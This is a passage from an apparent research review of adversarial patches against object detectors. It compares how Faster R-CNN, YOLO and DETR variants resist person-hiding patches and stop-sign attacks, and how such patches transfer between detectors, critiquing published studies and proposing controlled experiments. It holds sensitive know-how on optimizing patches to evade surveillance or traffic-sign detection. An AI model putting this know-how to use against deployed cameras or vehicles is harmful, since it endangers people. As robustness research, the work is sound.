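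A two-stage detector trained only on people would allow a direct test of whether the second stage helps resist hiding patches. Its region proposal network (RPN) separates people from background, so it is already a one-stage person detector. Researchers could optimize one patch to push the RPN's scores below a detection threshold and another to hide people from the complete detector. Both tests would use the same images and network weights, so a difference in how well the patches work would suggest that the second-stage head is responsible.

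### The number of candidate boxes

A detector with more candidate boxes has more chances to detect a person. This could explain why YOLOv2, with 845 boxes at 416 pixels, is easier to attack than Faster R-CNN, with about 20,000. This explanation fits YOLOv3 less well, since it has 10,647 boxes at 416 pixels and 25,200 at the 640 pixels used by Wu and colleagues.

The two Faster R-CNN models give another reason to doubt that more boxes protect a detector. On an 800 by 800 pixel image, a single feature map with nine anchors per position produces 22,500 boxes, while a typical feature pyramid produces about 160,000. Yet R50-FPN, which uses a pyramid, had an AP of 23.5 under its own patch, and R50-C4, which uses a single map, had 24.5 under its own. The models differ in other ways, but the larger number of boxes gave no visible protection.

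The number of proposals that reach the head may matter more. Researchers can reduce it from 1,000 to 300 or 100 without retraining the detector. They would need to optimize a new patch for each setting and compare the drop in AP it causes with the small drop on clean images. If the patch became much stronger with fewer proposals, the spare proposals would account for some of the resistance.

### Pooling over the whole object

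Wu, Dai and Xia attribute part of the resistance to pooling. The head uses features from the whole proposal, so a small disturbance affects only some of its input. They say that all these features contribute equally, but this is true only of the pooling step, because later layers can learn to rely more on some parts of the body than on others.

If pooling matters, the advantage of Faster R-CNN should shrink when a pattern spreads over more of the object. The *DPAttack* results fit this. The gap between YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN in the share of emptied images fell from 60 points with the 1 × 1 grid to 13.5 points with the 3 × 3 grid. But the gap may also have narrowed because the larger grid changed more pixels and because YOLOv4's share could not exceed 100%.

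Hu and colleagues' textures also fit the explanation, since Faster R-CNN was the easiest detector to fool when the pattern covered the whole shirt. PatchBandit's small squares do not fit it, but those attacks often needed only to change the predicted class.

Researchers could isolate the effect of pooling by fixing the number of changed pixels and varying only their arrangement, from one compact square to thin lines across the body. They should test both detectors with the same patterns on the same ground-truth boxes. If pooling protects Faster R-CNN, its advantage over the other detector should be largest with the compact square.

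### Receptive fields and downsampling

The second explanation in *DPAttack* is that Faster R-CNN has much smaller receptive fields than YOLOv4, so a local patch would disturb fewer of its features. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Wu, Dai and Xia infer the difference from how much each detector reduces the image, which they give as a factor of 4 for Faster R-CNN and 32 for YOLOv4.

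Comparing a downsampling factor of 4 for Faster R-CNN with 32 for YOLOv4 is unfair, because it compares the finest map of one detector with the coarsest map of the other. The original Faster R-CNN has one feature position per 16 pixels. With a feature pyramid, it has maps with one position per 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and the size of the proposal determines which map the head uses. For a person of 160 by 480 pixels, this is normally the 16-pixel map. YOLOv4 predicts from maps with one position per 8, 16 and 32 pixels.

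Downsampling doesn't determine the receptive field. In the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN, neighbouring positions on the feature map are 16 pixels apart, but each RPN score depends on a window of 228 by 228 pixels. Adding layers widens that window even if the spacing stays the same.

The results for R50-C4 and R50-FPN offer little support either, because the finer maps of R50-FPN did not give it a higher AP under its own patch. A cleaner experiment would change the receptive field without changing the spacing. Dilated filters make this possible because they widen the receptive field by leaving gaps between the positions they read. Researchers could train otherwise identical detectors with and without dilated filters, then optimize a patch on each.

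### Backbone and clean accuracy

YOLOv2 is a weaker detector than Faster R-CNN even without a patch, so a difference in how well they resist patches could reflect general detector quality. Wu and colleagues measured a clean AP of 63.6 for YOLOv2 and 82.2 for the R50-FPN version of Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 is a better match, with a clean AP of 81.6. Its own patch lowered its AP to 17.8, compared with 23.5 for R50-FPN, and their clean scores are too close to explain that gap. Lian and colleagues also found that the most accurate detectors were not necessarily the most robust.

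The backbones also differ. Faster R-CNN used ResNet-50 in these tests, while YOLOv3 uses Darknet-53. The backbone alone probably does not decide the outcome, because FCOS has the same type of backbone as R50-FPN but was far more vulnerable to the posters, though no poster targeted either detector alone.

RetinaNet would be a better comparison for Faster R-CNN than YOLO is. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN can both use ResNet-50 with a feature pyramid, the same training images and the same input size, so they would differ mainly in the number of stages. Researchers should train each design several times, because the two copies of R50-FPN differed by almost five points when tested against their own patches.

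### Image size during optimization

Wu and colleagues optimized and tested their YOLO patches on images of 640 by 640 pixels. For Faster R-CNN, they shrank each image's shortest side to 250 pixels during optimization but tested at 800. A person 150 pixels tall during optimization would be 480 pixels tall in the test, so the detector would process the patch at a very different scale.

Wu and colleagues chose 250-pixel images because lower resolution gave them stronger patches, although this looks like a handicap for the attack on Faster R-CNN. Small images may help because they leave fewer candidate boxes to suppress, or because they force the optimizer to use coarse shapes, which may survive changes of scale better than fine detail. Neither possibility shows that 250 pixels is the best size, and a mixture of sizes might work better.

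The T-shirt study suggests that this mismatch is not the only cause of the gap, because Faster R-CNN was still harder to fool when Xu and colleagues resized all their videos to 416 by 416 pixels. To measure the effect of image size, researchers could optimize patches on both types of detector at 250, 416, 640 and 800 pixels and test every patch at every size. If the gap disappeared when each detector was tested against its strongest patch, the image size used to optimize the patches would explain it.

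### Losses that target only the RPN

When attacking Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues used a loss that lowered only the objectness scores from the region proposal network, which don't directly affect the final confidence. These scores were a less useful target than the one the attack had on YOLO, which may be why the YOLOv2 patch worked better on Faster R-CNN than the patches made for Faster R-CNN.

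The T-shirt study again limits how much this can explain. Xu and colleagues directly lowered the person probability from the detection head, and Faster R-CNN still resisted better, by 13 points in the digital test and 10 on film. Hu and colleagues lowered the boxes' confidence scores and found Faster R-CNN more vulnerable in their filmed test. A loss on the final score can therefore produce either result.

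The missing experiment is to optimize three patches on the same R50-FPN model, with the same images and number of steps: one on the RPN's objectness, one on the head's person probability and one on both. The YOLOv2 patch would serve as a minimum standard. If the patch optimized on the head's person probability lowered AP well below 21.5, the weak loss would account for much of the resistance that Wu and colleagues measured.

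## Why patches transfer unevenly between detector types

A patch optimized on YOLO may fail on Faster R-CNN because Faster R-CNN is hard to attack, or only because the patch relies on details of YOLO. Testing the YOLO patch cannot separate these causes. Researchers also need to test a patch optimized on Faster R-CNN itself. The table gives hypothetical success rates for two detectors:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
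|---|---|---|
| Patch optimized on A | 90% | 15% |
| Patch optimized on B | 70% | 90% |

B's own patch hides 90% of people, so an attacker with a copy of B would succeed as often as an attacker with a copy of A. A test with only A's patch misses this and makes B look far safer than A. B would be hard to attack only if its own patch also failed, and even then a better optimization might succeed. Transfer can also be lopsided. Here, B's patch works well on A, but A's patch barely works on B.

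### AdvSerial: YOLO, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR

Huang and colleagues found this kind of lopsided transfer in *AdvSerial* (July 2026). They optimized clothing textures on YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a descendant of DETR in which each prediction draws on a small number of image positions. They then tested them on the other detectors.

| Optimized on | Tested on | Success rate |
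|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.19% to 61.90% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10% to 74.67% |

The study concerns surveillance cameras that look down on people. All five detectors were trained on COCO. The textures cover about 85% of the body, far more than an ordinary patch. A detection counts as a failure if it has the wrong class, a confidence of 0.5 or less, or an IoU of 0.5 or less, so the attack also counts as successful when the detector mislabels a person or misplaces the box.

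Huang and colleagues describe a digital test set of 3,696 rendered images, but the transfer results probably come from other images. A rate of 87.05% is impossible with 3,696 images, while every percentage in the table matches a whole number of images out of 525. Two of the study's other tests use 525 real photographs.

As a baseline, plain white, grey and random-noise clothes hid people from Faster R-CNN in 5.5% to 6.3% of cases. The weakest YOLO texture did no better than these clothes, and the strongest did about 24 percentage points better.

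Another result in the same study conflicts with this range. In a comparison with older attacks, the texture optimized on YOLOv2 succeeded on Faster R-CNN in 79.24% of cases, but no YOLO texture exceeded 29.90% in the transfer test. The seven older attacks, also optimized on YOLOv2, reached 20% to 30%, which agrees with the lower figures. The 79.24% may belong to a texture optimized on Faster R-CNN. If the label is correct, the texture transferred well, since its success rate fell only from 89.71% on YOLOv2 to 79.24% on Faster R-CNN.

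### Detection heads and training objectives

Huang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR to differences in detection heads and training objectives. The detectors do differ in both ways, but the study has no experiment that changes only the head or only the training objective.

The explanation also fits poorly with the lopsided results. If the difference between YOLO's and Deformable DETR's heads alone blocked transfer, it should block transfer equally in both directions. Yet the lowest success rate from Deformable DETR to YOLO is 12 points above the highest rate in the opposite direction. Either the YOLO models are easier to fool with any texture, or Deformable DETR produces stronger textures.

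A simulator test in the same study supports the explanation that some textures are stronger than others. It compared textures from all five detectors in five kinds of weather. In all five, Deformable DETR's texture succeeded more often than those from YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The accompanying pictures show YOLOv5's detections, and if the success rates are also for YOLOv5, Deformable DETR's texture worked better on YOLOv5 than YOLOv5's own.

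Results on newer YOLO models suggest that transfer depends more on image features than on the detector's head. The texture optimized on YOLOv2 lowered recall to 63.81% on YOLOv8n and 67.05% on YOLOv10n, but only to 92.38% on YOLOv12n. It still worked on YOLOv10n, which adds a single-box head, but mostly failed on YOLOv12n, which has a head similar to YOLOv8n's and differs mainly in its attention-based backbone. The three models also differ in other ways, so this is only a partial test of the head's role.

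Detector size may also affect transfer. Faster R-CNN needs about 23 times as much computation per image as YOLOv5n, the small YOLOv5 model in the study. But size cannot fully explain the differences, because YOLOv12n needs even less computation than YOLOv5n and still resisted patches.

### TriPatch's rows and columns

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports a transfer matrix for TriPatch on eight detectors, but labels it in two contradictory ways. The table's headings say that each column is the detector used for training and each row is the victim. The text says the reverse. For Faster R-CNN on the INRIA photographs, the choice of reading changes the conclusion:

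| mAP under attack | Columns are victims (text) | Columns are training detectors (table) |
|---|---|---|
| 32.21 to 44.25 | YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN's patch on YOLO |
| 1.15 to 36.86 | Faster R-CNN's patch on YOLO | YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN |

If the columns list the detectors being attacked, Faster R-CNN is the hardest to fool with patches trained on each of the seven YOLO models. If they list the detectors used for training, patches trained on Faster R-CNN are the least effective against each of the seven.

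One would usually expect the patch trained on a detector to be the strongest against that detector, which gives one way to choose between the readings. This is true for five of the eight detectors if columns are victims, but for only one if they are training detectors. The COCO half of the matrix doesn't help, because the count is six under both readings.

The YOLOv2 figures also favour the text's reading, in which columns are victim detectors. If columns were training detectors, YOLOv2's patch would lower Faster R-CNN's score to 1.15, while Faster R-CNN's own patch would leave it at 28.40. YOLOv2's patch would also lower every other detector's score more than that detector's own patch does, usually by a wide margin. If columns are victims, YOLOv2 is easy to attack, and every patch lowers its score to 1.15 or less. YOLOv4 is then the second-hardest detector to attack on average, which fits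 the driving study by Cao and colleagues.

The text is therefore probably right, and Faster R-CNN is hard to attack in this experiment. But poor transfer explains only part of its high scores, because even its own patch leaves it with an mAP of 28.40. The YOLO patches leave that score only 4 to 16 points higher. Under this reading, Faster R-CNN's patch also transfers well. It lowers YOLOv3's mAP to 11.49, slightly below the 11.98 from YOLOv3's own patch.

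### The driving study: the target matters more than the source

Cao and colleagues tested patches from eight detectors on all eight. The table averages their mAP results for patches made with the three-part loss, where a lower mAP means a stronger patch. The results cover eight datasets that the researchers did not use for optimization.

| Detector | Its own patch on it | Other detectors' patches on it | Its patch on the other detectors |
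|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 13 | 32 | 35 |
| YOLOv3 | 22 | 32 | 41 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 3 | 26 | 43 |
| YOLOv4 | 63 | 63 | 43 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 32 | 38 | 45 |
| YOLOv5 | 54 | 57 | 46 |
| Faster R-CNN | 35 | 42 | 42 |
| SSD | 51 | 46 | 40 |

Results depended more on the detector under attack than on the detector that supplied the patch. The averages in the third column range from 26 to 63, while those in the last column range only from 35 to 46. (Each average in the last column leaves out a different target, so small differences there mean little.)

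Transfer may be lopsided simply because some detectors are harder to attack than others. YOLOv4's patch lowered YOLOv2 to 28, but YOLOv2's patch lowered YOLOv4 only to 55. YOLOv4 was hard to attack with any of these patches. Even its own patch left it at 63, so the change of detector does not explain the weak effect of YOLOv2's patch.

Patches from each of the other six detectors left YOLOv4 with a higher mAP than Faster R-CNN, both with the three-part loss and with T-SEA. YOLOv2's patch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to 27, while Faster R-CNN's own patch lowered it only to 35. Wu and colleagues saw a smaller gap in the same direction.

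A patch can lower a detector's mAP yet hide people little more often than random noise does. T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 53, compared with 83 for random noise, but only 26% of images contained a person whom no box touched, compared with 23% for random noise. With the three-part loss, the share was 47%. Transfer from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN can therefore be nearly absent or substantial, depending on how researchers make the patch.

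### SwitchPatch: the opposite result on stop signs

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, found that patches transferred better from YOLO to Faster R-CNN than in the other direction. Their patch goes on a stop sign and should have no effect in ordinary light. Blue light is meant to make the sign disappear, and green light is meant to turn it into a traffic light in the detector's output. They simulated the lights on 2,000 street images with detectors trained on COCO. The table gives success rates for hiding:

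| Optimized on | Tested on YOLOv3 | Tested on YOLOv5 | Tested on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 95.6% | 57.5% | 82.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 50.0% | 91.2% | 83.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.5% | 36.7% | 90.6% |

All three detectors were about equally easy to attack with their own patches, so differences in white-box resistance cannot explain the uneven transfer. The YOLO patches worked better on Faster R-CNN than on the other YOLO detector, which contradicts a general rule that patches transfer best between detectors of the same family.

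But the patches sometimes disturbed Faster R-CNN without any coloured light. The detector's mAP on the signs was only 52.9 with the YOLOv3 patch in ordinary light. Some of the 82.5% may therefore reflect a patch that was already active, or a sign that was hard to recognize under any patch. A plain patch under the same blue light would have been a useful control.

Jiang and colleagues list hiding as the first goal in their set-up but label it as the second in their results. If the labels in the results are reversed, hiding succeeded in 41.0% and 52.7% of cases from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, and in 41.5% and 32.3% in the other direction. Transfer to Faster R-CNN would still be better on average, but by much less.

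In another version of the attack, the patch hides the sign when a frisbee is nearby. Patches transferred between YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 in 47% to 50% of cases, but between these models and EfficientDet in only 26% to 31%. EfficientDet is also a one-stage detector, so transfer can drop sharply even between detectors with the same number of stages.

### Shared image features

Two detectors may respond to the same patch because their backbones extract similar features. The cleanest evidence in these studies comes from image classifiers, which have no proposals, objectness scores or boxes. Jiang and colleagues trained five classifiers on the same traffic signs and tested patches meant to produce one wrong label under blue light and another under green.

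Patches achieved both goals in 37% to 52% of cases when transferred between two versions of the VGG network, and in 41% to 43% between two versions of ResNet. They did so in only 6% to 22% of cases between VGG and ResNet. The task and training data were the same, so the design of the network must account for much of the difference. But these patches were meant to produce particular false labels, and a patch meant to hide an object may depend less on the network's exact features.

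A direct test for detectors would train every combination of two backbones and two heads on the same images, for example ResNet-50 and Darknet-53 with the heads of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Researchers would then test a patch from each of the four detectors on the other three. If patches transferred well between heads but poorly between backbones, shared features would be the better explanation.

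### Shared training data

Detectors trained on the same photographs may learn the same cues for a person, such as the outline of the shoulders, which could help explain why patches transfer at all. Shared training data does not explain the uneven transfer in *AdvSerial* or in the stop-sign table above, because every detector in those tests was trained on COCO.

Training data could matter more for a patch that imitates another class, such as the teddy-bear patch of Thys and colleagues. Researchers could isolate this effect by training the same detector design on COCO and on a different set of photographs, then testing one patch on both. They would also need to train a second copy on COCO to measure how much transfer varies between training runs.

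### Objectness and class probability in the loss

A class loss might transfer better than an objectness loss, because every detector has a class score and many have no objectness score. But it could also transfer worse, since it may push a patch towards a false label that only one detector predicts.

Cao and colleagues ran the closest direct test, an ablation, but its objectness and class versions also used different methods to select boxes, and the results appear only in a chart.

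Their comparison of published patches is quantitative but less controlled. All the patches in the table below were optimized on YOLOv2. LAP and MVPatch are earlier attacks that, like NAP, use patches designed to look natural or inconspicuous.

| Patch | Score in the loss | Average mAP on seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 84 |
| Texture of Hu and colleagues | objectness | 72 |
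| LAP | objectness | 71 |
| *AdvART* | objectness × class | 70 |
| NAP | objectness × class | 70 |
| MVPatch | class | 67 |
| T-SEA | objectness | 50 |
| Cao and colleagues | objectness × class × IoU | 35 |

The only patch with a pure class loss falls between the objectness patches, which range from 50 to 72, so the choice of score doesn't predict transfer here. Overall strength predicts it better, since the two patches that transferred best also lowered YOLOv2 itself the furthest, to 21 and 13, while the other five left it between 66 and 75. A patch that hardly works on its own detector in these images is weak evidence of which score transfers best.

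A fair test would optimize two patches on the same YOLOv3 model, one on objectness and one on class probability, with the same boxes, images and number of steps. Researchers should stop optimizing both when they are equally strong on YOLOv3. Otherwise, one patch may transfer better only because it is stronger.

### Optimizing on several detectors

An attacker who does not know which detector a camera uses can optimize one patch on several. In the simplest version, the loss is a weighted sum:

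L = w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂

L₁ and L₂ are the losses on two detectors, and the weights determine how much each one counts. Suppose a change to one pixel lowers the loss on YOLO by 0.03 and raises the loss on Faster R-CNN by 0.03. Optimizing on YOLO alone would favour this change, but with equal weights it leaves the sum unchanged. A change that lowers both losses by 0.02 would be favoured instead because it reduces the sum, although it does less against YOLO. Optimizing the sum therefore favours patterns that work on both detectors, but less well on each than a patch optimized for that detector alone.

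A patch that works on the detectors included in the summed loss may not transfer to a detector left out of it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, optimizing a patch against both YOLOv2 and R50-FPN, instead of YOLOv2 alone, made it slightly stronger on R50-C4, which is similar in design to R50-FPN, but much weaker on YOLOv3. The choice of detectors probably matters more than their number, because including a detector unlike the target can steer the optimization away from patterns that would have worked.

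T-SEA needs only one detector because it randomly alters that detector's layers during optimization, which keeps the patch from depending on any single detail of the detector. Cao and colleagues use the same procedure, and their patch, optimized on YOLOv2 alone, transferred best in the comparison above. T-SEA's weaker patch was optimized with the same random changes, so they cannot explain the difference between the two.

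Comparing this approach with true joint optimization would require using the same loss, images and total number of detector evaluations for both. Researchers could optimize patches on YOLOv2 alone, on an altered YOLOv2, on YOLOv2 with YOLOv3, and on YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN, then test all four kinds of patch on detectors that weren't used to optimize any of them.
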